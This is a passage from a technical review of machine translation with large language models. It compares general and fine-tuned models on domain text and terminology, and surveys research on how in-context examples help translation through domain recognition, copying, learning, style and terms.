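|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.5 | 93.7 | 97.9 |
| GPT-4o | 85.2 | 89.5 | 92.8 |

Half of the code score depends on the number of code blocks, and a file loses the other 50 points if the code in any block has changed. An average of 85.2 means that GPT-4o altered code in at most 14 of the 50 files. The same calculation gives at most 4 files for Claude. These numbers are still worrying because people copy and run the instructions. Longer files scored lower, especially on links.

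None of these scores measures whether the German is correct. A file could get full marks with every sentence mistranslated.

### How large the gap is now

GPT-4 and Llama-2 date from 2023, and much stronger models have appeared since. In *PAMT*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested some of these newer models on German-English text from several domains. The table compares three large general models with a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on translated sentences.

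| Model | IT, BLEU | Medical, BLEU | Medical, COMET | Koran, BLEU | Koran, COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.2 | 41.9 | 84.2 | 17.7 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.2 | 41.4 | 84.2 | 17.9 | 74.9 |
| GPT-5 | 36.9 | 43.0 | 84.3 | 18.8 | 75.5 |
| Fine-tuned 7B model | 40.6 | 43.8 | 84.4 | 21.1 | 74.7 |

On IT text, GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o, and the small fine-tuned model beat GPT-5 by 3.7 BLEU points. On COMET, however, the fine-tuned model and DeepSeek-V3 practically tied on IT text, with scores of 84.1 and 83.9. On the Koran, GPT-5 had a lower BLEU score than the fine-tuned model but a higher COMET score. Large general models therefore seem to convey the meaning of this kind of public text about as well as a small specialised model, and to differ from it mostly in wording.

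Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Domain Knowledge at Inference Time for LLM Translation*, found modest differences between language models too. Without examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 86.6 COMET on legal text and 88.2 on medical text, compared with 84.8 and 85.2 for the smaller Gemma-2 27B. Gemini gained less from retrieved examples. Its medical score is well above the 84.3 that Ye and colleagues reported for the newer GPT-5, though the two papers' COMET scores may not be comparable.

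The gap is probably larger on a company's private text. Without examples, GPT-4 trailed SAP's model by 4.6 COMET points, far more than any difference on public IT text. A current model might well narrow that gap, since it would make fewer ordinary mistakes, but it would still have to guess at any terms that SAP has never published.

The newest models score similarly on general text. The Tencent Hunyuan Team's *Hy-MT3* (2026) reports results on the general test set of WMT26, the 2026 edition of the main yearly machine translation competition. Language models judged the translations on a 100-point scale, giving GPT-6.1 Sol 89.5, Claude Opus 5.5 89.2 and Gemini 4 Argon 87.1. But general tests omit requirements that matter in specialised work. Video game text, for instance, contains placeholders and formatting tags, and one broken tag can break the game. Tencent's model, which uses only 3 billion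 parameters at a time, matched or beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on game text after training on such material. Tencent ran that evaluation with the team behind its game Honor of Kings, so the test was hardly neutral, but the result fits the pattern of small specialised models performing about as well as much larger general ones.

### Terminology

The remaining weakness is clearest in terminology. Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash translate sentences from an earlier WMT terminology task without its term lists. Each model produced the expected term in about 38% of cases. Acceptable synonyms counted as misses, so the translations were better than that figure suggests, but a client with a fixed vocabulary would have had to correct most of the terms.

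Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, don't obviously solve this. Ye and colleagues argue that the extra steps can lead a model away from the required terms. They cite as evidence that terminology accounts for 12.2% of the errors made by OpenAI's o1, compared with 10.7% of those made by Gemini 2.0 Flash, which doesn't reason in this way. But o1 had the better overall error score (0.50 against 0.73, where lower is better), so it may well have made fewer terminology errors in total.

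Models do far better when they are given the terms in advance. At the WMT26 terminology task, systems translated documents of about 2,000 words on engineering and medicine with a dictionary supplied. According to the official results that Liao and Melero reproduce, the best of 22 submissions used the required term 95.7% of the time on average, compared with 96.4% for the human reference translations. So when a model gets a term wrong, it is usually because it wasn't told which term to use.

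WMT (2026) nevertheless describes the translation of terminology-heavy text as "still far from saturation". Its organisers consider the translation of single sentences nearly solved, but not that of whole documents, partly because it is hard to combine accurate terms with good writing. Liao and Melero give an example from the English-Polish task, where the dictionary has the same Polish term for "boot lid" and "trunk lid". A system that follows the dictionary must translate "both the boot lid and the trunk lid" as "both the boot lid and the boot lid". A neural quality metric scored a version that departed from the dictionary higher, and most human editors would also prefer that version.

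A system's high rank on general text is also a poor guide to how well it translates terminology. Hauksdóttir and Steingrímsson (2025) tested systems from WMT 2025 on official documents of the European Economic Area, translated from English into Icelandic. The system that handled the terms best was an online service with unremarkable scores on general text. *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (Gebeşce, Safa and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar competition for scientific texts in English and Turkish. One task was to correct the terms in a translation using a glossary. GGLab's *Sigturk Shared Task Eacl26* (2026), a summary by the organisers' research group, reports that a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters beat GPT-5.2 at this task, though models still fell well short of human experts.

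Many translation jobs come with old translations but no dictionary. WMT26 added a track for this situation, in which systems must work out the terms and style from a set of sample translations.

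## How examples in a prompt change a model's output

Researchers have three main explanations for why examples in a prompt improve a translation. The examples may help the model recognise the task and the domain. The model may copy words and phrases from them. Or it may learn something new from them, such as one company's term for a stored product record. All three can happen in the same prompt, but they have different implications for how many examples a user needs, how closely the examples must resemble the new sentence, and whether their translations must be correct.

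### Recognising the task and the domain

Most documents are consistent throughout, so a biography keeps giving facts about a life and a software manual keeps using software terms. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer what sort of document it is reading. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) argues that examples in a prompt trigger the same inference. In the paper's example, the prompt reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", and GPT-3 continues with "Polish" because the earlier lines suggest a text that pairs names with nationalities, as biographies do.

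Bayesian inference means revising the probability of each hypothesis as evidence comes in. The hypotheses in the paper are "concepts", a broad notion that covers both the kind of text and the task. A simpler version takes domains as the hypotheses and assumes that the examples *E* affect the translation only by indicating the domain. The probability of a translation *y* for a source *x* is then

```
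p(y | x, E) = Σ_d p(y | x, d) · p(d | x, E)
```

where the sum runs over the domains *d*. The first factor is how probable the translation would be if the model were certain of the domain. The second is how probable that domain is, given the sentence and the examples.

Suppose the source is the single word "Ordner", with no context, and the model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the text being about software. It would translate the word as "folder" with probability 0.95 in software and 0.3 elsewhere, where "steward" and "ring binder" are also likely translations. These numbers are invented. Without examples, the probability of "folder" is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.56. Adding an example that is ten times as likely to occur in software as elsewhere raises the odds of software from 0.4 : 0.6 to 4 : 0.6, and each further example of this kind multiplies the odds by ten again.

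| Examples | Probability of software | Probability of "folder" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.985 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.949 |

The first example produces most of the improvement, and by the third there is almost nothing left to gain. Any typical software sentence would work as an example, even if it doesn't contain the word "Ordner". The calculation also implies a limit to how much identifying the domain can help. If a company requires an unusual term that has a probability of only 0.02 under the model even in software text, that probability stays at 0.02 even when the domain is certain.

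Xie and colleagues tested their theory on artificial data so they could control everything the networks had seen. They generated 1,000 training documents from five concepts, each a different set of rules for which symbols tend to follow which, and trained small networks on them. The networks then completed prompts with up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and their length. It did not improve when the training documents all came from one concept, which left nothing to infer. The networks also failed on prompts built from concepts absent from the training data.

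In the theory, the length of examples matters because a prompt puts unrelated sentences side by side. Each join between examples adds noise, and an example has to carry more information about the concept than the join takes away, which is easier for a long example. Interface strings are short, so they may be weaker evidence than a sentence from a statute, although a string like "Datei konnte nicht gespeichert werden" clearly comes from software. In some of the artificial settings, accuracy was lower with one example than with none, and it took several more examples to recover. Xie and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar layout of the prompt interfered at first.

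In their experiment, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points. This fits the simple formula badly, because the order of the examples makes no difference to the calculation for "Ordner". Real networks therefore approximate this kind of inference at best. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) still applies it to full-sized language models, using one Bayesian model for both examples in a prompt and activation steering, in which researchers add a vector to the model's internal state instead of adding text to its input.

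### Copying from the examples

Language models also have a mechanism for repeating patterns from earlier text. An attention head is a component that, at each token, assigns weights to the earlier tokens and brings in information from those with the highest weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a type called an induction head, which completes repeated patterns. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text, an induction head raises the probability of B when A appears again.

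This takes two layers, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains. Suppose an example in the prompt contains "could not be saved". A head in an earlier layer adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "not" carries a record of "could". When the translation reaches "could", a head in a later layer attends to "not" because of that record, and makes "not" more likely as the next word. One layer wouldn't be enough, because the later head can match the new "could" to "not" only after the earlier head has added this record. The paper shows this in a simplified network with two layers and one head in each, trained only on lists of items and labels.

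In the software prompt from the start, an induction head can help produce "could not be" for the new sentence, but it can't supply "opened", because the only words that follow "be" in the examples are "saved" and "deleted".

A model can copy any sequence in its prompt, even one it has never seen before. It could therefore reproduce a product name, or SAP's French term for an item master, as long as an example contains it. If copying is why examples help, they should help more when they overlap more with the new sentence, and an example that is only from the same domain should help little.

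To copy the right English phrase from an example, the model must first match the German of the new sentence with the German of the example, then find the corresponding English. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) found attention heads that could contribute to this. In translation between Chinese and English, some heads focus on the words of the source sentence, and others on signs that the task is translation, such as the names of the languages and the colons after them.

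Copying is easiest to notice when it causes errors. *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation with Finetuning and In-Context Learning* (2023) describes sentences that a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model translated correctly without examples but got badly wrong with them. In one common type of failure, the model copied text from the source or from the examples.

Models may also copy less from examples than they could. In *Reasoning about In-Context Samples for Machine-Translation*, Bouthors, Crego and Yvon (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to list useful phrase pairs, such as "raised funds" and "a levé des fonds", before translating. The model takes these pairs from up to three retrieved examples where it can, and translates the remaining phrases itself. It was trained on lists that a larger model produced. On average, it beat a model fine-tuned on the same data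 without the lists in 14 of 16 combinations of language and domain. It also beat that model on GNOME text, which neither had seen in fine-tuning.

That suggests the ordinary model wasn't using some of the helpful phrases in its examples. But the gain didn't depend on the number of examples in the prompt, and if it came purely from copying, it would probably grow with more examples. Some of the benefit may come from breaking the sentence into parts.

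### Learning something new from the prompt

Recognition and plain copying would not let a model translate a language it has never seen. In *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, Pei, Liu and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this with Manchu, a critically endangered language of northeast China. They gave GPT-4o 337 Manchu sentences to translate into English and added resources to the prompt step by step. The last column gives a neural network's score, out of 100, for similarity of meaning.

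| Prompt | BLEU | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence only | 3.4 | 34.2 |
| With word analysis and dictionary entries | 7.6 | 61.1 |
| With ten random examples as well | 7.7 | 60.9 |
| With ten similar examples instead | 8.8 | 61.4 |

The dictionary helped by far the most. With it in the prompt, random examples added almost nothing. That would be expected if random examples mainly show the model what the task is, since the instructions already did that. Similar examples added a little over one BLEU point. The English side of the examples was machine-translated from Chinese, so better examples might have helped more.

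To test how much Manchu the models had learned in training, Pei and colleagues enciphered the Manchu text, replacing each vowel with the next vowel and each consonant with the next consonant, so that "amban" became "encep". They enciphered the dictionary and examples the same way but left the English unchanged. No training text contains these words, so the model had to rely on the prompt for their meaning. Most models' scores fell only slightly, but DeepSeek-V3's fell further, possibly because it had learned some Manchu from its large Chinese training corpus.

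The models were therefore using word meanings that they could only have found in the prompt, which is learning in a fairly strong sense. But the test is limited as evidence about examples, because every enciphered prompt included dictionary entries that state the mapping directly, and nobody tested the cipher with examples alone. The cipher also leaves Manchu grammar intact.

The phrase "gvsai ejen" literally means "ruler of the banner", and the model translated it that way until the prompt included an entry for the whole phrase. The model then gave the correct title, "Lieutenant-General". Software terms made up of ordinary words pose a similar problem.

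Another sentence ended in "sarkv", a verb form that leaves out its subject, and the model first translated it as "it is unknown who has killed one bandit". One of the similar examples ended in the same word and was translated as "I don't know who stole it." With that example in the prompt, the model wrote "I do not know who killed one bandit." It used the example's subject and construction but kept the verb from its first translation, which is more flexible than repeating a string.

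Explanations helped less than examples. Excerpts from a grammar book hardly changed the scores, and asking the model to analyse the sentence before translating lowered them, because its analysis often contained mistakes. Larger models scored much higher with the same dictionary entries and examples. BLEU rose from 0.3 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to 6.3 for a 70-billion-parameter one, and DeepSeek-V3 reached 12.4. Small models often failed to follow the instructions at all, so the gap doesn't only reflect how well each model learned from the prompt.

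### Examples with wrong answers

Wrong answers in a prompt's examples should make a model's output worse if the model learns from the examples, but may not matter much if it only uses them to recognise the task. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this on 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, with models from 774 million to 175 billion parameters. They gave the models 16 examples, then replaced the correct answers with random ones from the same set of options, so a glowing film review might be labelled "negative".

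Replacing the correct answers in the examples with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The models still did clearly better than with no examples. Using more than eight examples helped little further, whether the answers were correct or random.

Other changes lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example texts with random sentences from an unrelated corpus, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most of the setups they tried. Replacing the options with random English words took 5 to 16 points off the scores of models that predict the answer from the text. Leaving out either the texts or the answers, so that the examples no longer came in pairs, removed most or all of the benefit. The models mainly used the kind of text, the range of possible answers and the format. Together with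 the early levelling-off, these results are strong evidence for recognition.

It's less clear what this means for specialised text. The largest single loss, nearly 14 points, was on a dataset of financial news with the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. Whether a sentence about a company's results counts as good or bad news may depend on conventions that a general model knows less well, in which case it can learn from the answers in the examples, but this is a guess from one dataset. Gutiérrez and colleagues (2022) offer some support from biomedical text, where they found GPT-3 with a few examples weaker than small fine-tuned models at extracting information. A handful of examples is enough to show what the task is, but probably not to convey all the rules annotators used to decide what to mark.

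Min and colleagues also picked their examples at random. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) repeated the test with examples chosen for their similarity to the question, and random answers caused a significant drop on almost every dataset. The drop makes sense if models copy answers from the examples, because the answer to a nearly identical question is a good guess at the new answer. Replacing it with a random one removes useful information and may mislead the model. Translation with retrieved examples is much closer to this second test than to the original.

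*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separated recognition from learning more directly by comparing three kinds of prompt on 16 classification datasets. The first had correct labels. The second had random labels, so the model could recognise the task but not learn from the pairings. The third replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, such as 1 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", and reassigned them for each test question, so the model could work out what they meant only from the examples.

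With random labels, accuracy stayed about the same regardless of model size or the number of examples. Even models with 350 million parameters beat chance by 5 to 10 points. With arbitrary symbols, small models mostly did worse than with random labels, but accuracy rose with both model size and the number of examples. Given 16 examples, the two largest models of the GPT-3 and OPT families did as well with symbols as with the correct labels. Pan and colleagues concede that this success with symbols might still be an advanced form of recognition, if the model maps the pattern back to something it learned in training.

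These results help explain the SAP study. Llama-2's gain in BLEU extended to general text, which suggests the examples helped it recognise the task. GPT-4 gained only on SAP text, so its gain must have come from something specific to SAP. Recognising the domain could account for part of that gain, but to produce terms that SAP has never published, the model also has to copy or learn them from the examples.

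The random-label test has no exact equivalent in translation, because a translation isn't chosen from a short list. But *An Empirical Study of In-context Learning in LLMs for Machine Translation* (Chitale, Gala and Dabre, 2024) reports that examples from a related task, rather than translation itself, were enough if their outputs came from the same distribution as the desired translations. A model evidently benefits a lot from seeing what the output should look like, even when the example inputs are of the wrong kind.

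### What happens inside the model

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares two kinds of attention head that may be responsible for in-context learning, induction heads and function vector heads. The output of a function vector head works as a compact description of a task. If one averages that output over many prompts for a task and adds it to the model's computation, the model can perform the task without any examples.

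Yin and Steinhardt disabled function vector heads and induction heads separately in 12 models by replacing each head's output with an average, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Disabling function vector heads caused a large drop in accuracy. Disabling induction heads also seemed to lower accuracy, but a few heads have both functions. When the top function vector heads were left intact, models with more than a billion parameters lost no more accuracy from disabling induction heads than from disabling random heads. The two types mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

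This weakens the claim that induction heads drive few-shot learning in general. The original evidence for that claim came from a different measure, how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in all but the smallest models, although the difference shrank as models grew. Translating repetitive documentation with similar sentences in the prompt may well be more like continuing a long text than like the short tasks in this study. So copying could still matter in specialised translation, even if it contributes little elsewhere. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function vector heads start as induction heads early in training and change later, which suggests that the two mechanisms are related.

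Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for separate heads responsible for task recognition and task learning, the two abilities that Pan and colleagues had distinguished. Recognition heads push the model's internal state towards the whole set of possible labels, and learning heads turn it towards the correct one. Most of the strongest induction heads are associated with recognition. The top 10% of induction heads ranked on average around the top 20% for recognition but only around the middle for learning. Copying labels from the examples thus seems to make the possible answers available, and other heads select among them. In translation, copying might similarly make the examples' vocabulary available without settling which word fits, as with "saved" and "deleted" above.

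All of that comes mainly from tasks with very short answers. Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, extended the method to whole sentences, in 20 translation directions with English on one side. Their prompts had five examples and no instructions, and they spoiled the examples in two ways. In one version, the translations were correct but in a mixture of wrong languages. In the other, the right language was there but each translation was a random, unrelated sentence. They then restored one head at a time to its normal activity and measured

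```
Δ_h = log p(y | Ẽ, x, a_h ← ā_h) − log p(y | Ẽ, x)
```

Here *Ẽ* stands for the spoiled examples, *ā_h* for the average activity of head *h* with good examples, and *y* for the next token of the correct translation. A large Δ means the head carries the information that spoiling the examples removed. Since a sentence has many tokens, Δ was measured at the point where the good and spoiled examples led to the most different predictions.

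Very few attention heads mattered, about 5 of 1,024 in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The heads that carry the target language were largely different from those that carry the requirement to preserve the meaning, and each set was nearly the same in every translation direction. When Lasnier and colleagues added the average output of about 1% of the heads of each type to a prompt with neither examples nor instructions, the model translated about as well as it did when explicitly told to translate between the two languages.

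So a few averaged vectors can reproduce much of the effect of examples, even though they can't contain the wording of any particular example. This is the clearest support for recognition in translation itself, but it concerns recognition of the task rather than the domain. The sentences came from the general test set FLORES, and the baseline was a plain instruction, which a user can give without examples. It is not known whether similar vectors could carry information about a domain, and it is hard to see how an average could carry a company's list of terms.

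### Translation as continuing a coherent text

*In-context Learning as Maintaining Coherency* (Sia and Duh, 2023) proposes that a model with examples in its prompt is chiefly keeping a text consistent. On this view, examples help when they and the new sentence could plausibly belong together. Sia and Duh tested this on GPT-Neo, Bloom and XGLM, using models of about 3 billion parameters each.

Their first experiment tested translation from English to French on four kinds of text: biomedical text, social media posts, TED talks and the Wikipedia-based FLORES. For each test set, they drew five random examples from each of the four sources. Examples from the matching source gave the best or joint-best score in 8 of 12 cases. The differences were small. Bloom scored 28.7 BLEU on biomedical text with biomedical examples and between 27.7 and 28.5 with examples from the other sources. GPT-Neo did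 best with FLORES examples on every test set.

The models had nevertheless recognised the domain. Sia and Duh measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. For biomedical source sentences, Bloom's perplexity was 16 after biomedical examples and 23 to 26 after the other examples. GPT-Neo showed almost the same difference, yet it translated these sentences slightly better after FLORES examples. Recognising a domain is evidently not enough to translate it better. The model also needs to have learned what the domain's translations look like, and models this small may not have.

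FLORES has an advantage partly because its sentences are nearly twice as long as those from the talks or social media. When Sia and Duh restricted the other sources to sentences of 5 to 10 words, GPT-Neo's scores fell in every pairing, by up to 2 BLEU points. This agrees with Xie and colleagues' prediction that longer examples carry more evidence. It also suggests that prompts made entirely of interface strings may work less well, because the strings are short.

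The second experiment used 120 TED talks. For each sentence, the prompt contained either five examples from other talks or five from the same talk. The table gives BLEU scores for English-to-French translation. Word overlap is the share of words that the examples' source sentences have in common with the new sentence.

| Examples | GPT-Neo | Bloom | XGLM | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other talks, random | 26.3 | 35.2 | 27.1 | 0.31 |
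| Other talks, closest in meaning | 26.8 | 35.1 | 25.6 | 0.49 |
| Other talks, most shared words | 27.1 | 35.1 | 25.3 | 0.75 |
| Same talk, random | 27.4 | 35.9 | 26.6 | 0.34 |
| Same talk, the five preceding sentences | 28.1 | 36.9 | 28.6 | 0.40 |

The five preceding sentences worked best here, and in eight of the nine combinations of model and language that Sia and Duh tried, even though they shared far fewer words with the new sentence than the examples chosen for overlap did. If the main benefit came from copying shared words, the examples chosen for overlap would have done better.

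The examples seem to help because they come from the same part of the same talk. Shuffling the five sentences made no difference, so coherence in the everyday sense doesn't quite explain the effect. The model may be recognising a much narrower domain, a single speaker on a single subject. Copying may also contribute, since neighbouring sentences tend to repeat the same few names and key terms, and a measure that counts every word equally barely reflects this repetition.

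For a translator working through a document, the preceding sentences are also the easiest examples to get, but the experiment used human translations of them. When Sia and Duh used the model's own translations instead in a preliminary test, the results were worse than with random examples. Similar sentences from earlier in the same talk did better than the preceding five, but mostly because they were longer. When the total length was equal, the difference was half a BLEU point or less.

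Software documentation is repetitive in a way that TED talks are not. If a sentence in a manual shares 75% of its words with a new one, it may be the same instruction for a different button. In a talk, the shared words are likely to be "and", "the" and "people". The advantage of nearby text over similar text could therefore be smaller for software documentation, or disappear.

The effect also varied between sentences, which the averages don't show. Compared with an instruction and no examples, using the preceding sentences as examples raised GPT-Neo's BLEU score for 62% of French translations and lowered it for 29%.

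## Whether the examples supply style or terminology

The pair "Datei konnte nicht gespeichert werden" and "The file could not be saved" can help a model by confirming that "Datei" means a file and by showing that this program's English messages use "could not be" rather than "unable to". If terms like "file" help most, a user could put a glossary in the prompt instead of examples. If the phrasing helps more, English messages from the same program might be enough, even without the German.

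### Large gains in BLEU, smaller ones in COMET

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Narrowing the Gap between Zero- and Few-shot Machine Translation by Matching Styles*, tested GPT-3.5 on the law, medical and Koran parts of the multi-domain benchmark. They compared it with a conventional Transformer trained on the same domains. These are the average scores for German to English:

| System | BLEU | COMET |
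|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 31.4 | 82.1 |
| GPT-3.5, five retrieved examples | 47.6 | 84.6 |
| Transformer trained on the domains | 41.4 | 80.4 |

The examples added 16.2 points of BLEU but only 2.5 of COMET. Tan and colleagues conclude that the translations without examples already conveyed the meaning and differed from the references mainly in style. The two gains alone are weak evidence for this, because even 2.5 points of COMET may be a real improvement in quality by the thresholds that Kocmi and colleagues found.

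The Transformer's scores support the conclusion better. It scored 10 BLEU points higher than GPT-3.5 did without examples, but 1.7 COMET points lower. A system that had learned a corpus's wording without translating more accurately would show this pattern.

Tan and colleagues also looked at the phrasing directly and found that, with examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5's translations shared far more three-word sequences with those examples. To compare grammar, they parsed each translation and its reference into trees of phrases and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into the other. Translations made with examples needed fewer edits. The comparison left out the words themselves, so a glossary could hardly have produced this difference.

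One of their legal sentences reads "Die Informationen sind zur Erfuellung der Beaufsichtigungsaufgabe nach Unterabsatz 1 bestimmt". Without examples, GPT-3.5 wrote that the information "is intended to fulfill the supervisory task according to subparagraph 1". The search found a stored sentence that differed only in having "Aufgabe" (task) instead of "Beaufsichtigungsaufgabe" (supervisory task). With that sentence and its English translation in the prompt, GPT-3.5 adopted the translation's phrases "for the purpose of" and "referred to in". The model had already translated the terms acceptably, so the example supplied legal phrasing.

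### Showing the model only the target language

If examples help through their phrasing, sentences in the target language alone should be enough. Tan and colleagues tested this with a prompt that contains no translated pairs. The model first translates the sentence without help. A search program uses that draft to find similar sentences in the target-language half of the training data. The model then translates the original again, with these sentences in the prompt and an instruction to match their style.

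They report that this closes about 70% of the gap between zero-shot and few-shot translation. The table shows that share recomputed from their BLEU scores, with five sentences or pairs in each prompt. The averages come from a fuller set of results and differ slightly from those above.

| Model and direction | No examples | Target sentences only | Full pairs | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
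| GPT-3.5, into English | 33.2 | 42.2 | 47.9 | 61% |
| GPT-3.5, into German | 27.9 | 37.4 | 41.4 | 70% |
| Llama 2 7B, into English (law only) | 32.5 | 46.1 | 58.9 | 52% |
| Llama 2 7B, into German | 19.9 | 25.2 | 41.5 | 25% |

The 70% average is the best case, and the Koran results raised it. For GPT-3.5 translating into German, the share was 51% in law and 57% in medicine, but on the Koran, German sentences alone scored higher than full sentence pairs (23.5 against 20.3).

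For Llama 2 translating into German, the share was only about a quarter. With full pairs, this small model caught up with GPT-3.5, but with German sentences alone it stayed 12 points behind. Tan and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on how well a model already translates. That's plausible, since a poor draft makes a poor search query, and a model that misinterprets the source needs examples of how similar sentences were translated.

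As Li and colleagues point out, the test also doesn't separate style from terminology, because target-language sentences contain terms too. For the legal sentence above, the search found an English sentence containing "the supervisory task".

Matching the style of these sentences can also introduce errors. In the same example, GPT-3.5 changed "subparagraph 1" to "paragraph 1", which is a different passage in a statute. In another example, a reference to "Article 34 (1bis)" became a reference to paragraph 1 of that article. Tan and colleagues describe the second case as similar in meaning, but a lawyer would probably read the two references as pointing to different provisions.

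### Examples compared with term lists

Li and colleagues compared examples with term lists more directly, using the same three domains and two models, Gemma-2 27B and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. They tried four kinds of help:

- **Retrieved examples:** the three training pairs whose German side best matches the new sentence in a keyword search.
- **Retrieved terms:** entries from a dictionary built from the same training pairs.
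- **Generated examples:** three related German sentences with translations, all written by the model itself.
- **Generated terms:** a list of key terms from the sentence, with translations the model proposes.

The benchmark had no dictionary, so a language model extracted term pairs from about 70,000 training pairs, those the search had returned for at least one test sentence. A German term could have several English translations, such as "directive" and "guideline" for "Richtlinie". The prompt listed the possible translations of each term found in the new sentence, with an instruction to choose among them.

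These are the COMET scores:

| Model and domain | No help | Retrieved terms | Retrieved examples | Generated terms | Generated examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, law | 84.8 | 85.9 | 88.6 | 85.2 | 86.0 |
| Gemma, medical | 85.2 | 87.8 | 89.9 | 87.1 | 88.1 |
| Gemma, Koran | 75.1 | 74.6 | 76.7 | 75.7 | 76.1 |
| Gemini, law | 86.6 | 86.9 | 89.3 | 86.7 | 87.2 |
| Gemini, medical | 88.2 | 88.5 | 89.9 | 88.1 | 88.8 |
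| Gemini, Koran | 76.3 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 76.9 | 76.7 |

Retrieved examples gave the best score in five of the six rows. Term lists helped Gemma in law and medicine but barely helped Gemini, presumably because it could already handle most of the terms. Li and colleagues conclude that examples consistently outperform terms and retrieval consistently outperforms generation.

The Koran corpus is an exception to both conclusions. Gemini did best there with terms it had generated, although it gained only 0.6 points. Retrieved terms lowered both models' scores. Li and colleagues found that common German terms in this corpus have several equally valid English translations, so a model can choose a valid one that the reference doesn't use.

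The term lists may have contributed even less than the table suggests. Every prompt with retrieved terms also included three fixed examples from the domain, to show the model how to use such a list. In a separate test, fixed examples without a term list scored higher than the prompts with retrieved terms, for both models in all three domains. That test used six examples rather than three, so the comparison isn't exact, but it gives little evidence that the lists themselves helped.

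### Splitting examples into terms and templates

To find out what the retrieved examples contribute, Li and colleagues took them apart. They ran this experiment with Gemini:

1. They retrieved three examples for each test sentence, as before.
2. They extracted the term pairs from those three examples only, which gave a short term list for each sentence.
3. They replaced the terms in both languages with a mask, which left a template.
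4. They had Gemini translate each sentence with only the term list, then with only the templates, and compared the scores with those for no examples and for complete examples.

For the file message, the term list might contain "Datei = file" and "gespeichert = saved". The template would pair "___ konnte nicht ___ werden" with "The ___ could not be ___."

The short term lists worked better than the large dictionary because they contained only translations that occurred in similar sentences. They raised COMET by 0.8 points in law and 0.5 in medicine, while the dictionary raised it by 0.3 in both. Complete examples raised it by 2.9 points in law and 2.0 in medicine in this experiment, slightly more than in the main table. Terms therefore account for roughly a quarter of the gain, and templates account for almost all the rest, about 2 points in law and 1.5 in medicine.

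Li and colleagues conclude that retrieved examples mainly help a model match the publication style of a corpus. They describe this as adaptation to a much narrower domain than law or medicine. The templates are good evidence that terms aren't the main benefit in these tests. But "style" here is a broad category that includes everything the extraction didn't mark as a term.

### Corpus style or reusable phrases

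The template "The ___ could not be ___" counts as style under this definition, but it also supplies most of the translation of the new sentence "Datei konnte nicht geöffnet werden". A translator who found it in a translation memory would call it a fuzzy match. Retrieved examples are chosen because they resemble the new sentence, so their templates often contain the phrases needed to translate it.

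Static examples help separate style from terminology, since they show how a corpus is written but usually don't resemble the input sentence. Li and colleagues tested six static examples from each domain. The table shows how much of the gain from three retrieved examples the static examples achieved.

| Model and domain | No examples | Six static examples | Three retrieved examples | Share of the gain |
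|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, law | 86.6 | 87.2 | 89.3 | 22% |
| Gemini, medical | 88.2 | 89.1 | 89.9 | 53% |
| Gemma, law | 84.8 | 86.3 | 88.6 | 39% |
| Gemma, medical | 85.2 | 88.2 | 89.9 | 64% |
| Gemma, Koran | 75.1 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 75% |

For Gemini on the Koran, neither kind of example made a real difference, with 76.4 for both against 76.3 without examples.

In law, static examples raised Gemini's score by 0.6 points, while templates of retrieved examples raised it by about 2, even though the static examples still had all their terms and the templates had none. Most of the gain in law probably comes from phrases that the new sentence shares with similar ones, since static examples should have helped about as much if the benefit were mainly the general style of EU legislation. In medicine the difference is smaller, 0.9 points against about 1.5, so general style may explain more of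 the gain.

The static examples weren't varied, though. Of the six medical pairs, two report results from the same drug trials and three describe glass containers with rubber stoppers. A broader set might have conveyed more of the corpus's style.

Tan and colleagues have further evidence that close matches matter. They retrieved the 100 most similar training pairs for each sentence, sorted them into four groups of 25 by similarity, and took the examples from one group at a time. These are GPT-3.5's average BLEU scores for German to English with five examples:

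| Source of the five examples | Full pairs | English sentences only |
|---|---|---|
| Closest 25 | 47.9 | 42.2 |
| Next 25 | 38.8 | 36.1 |
| Farthest 25 | 38.1 | 35.7 |
| No examples | 33.2 | 33.2 |

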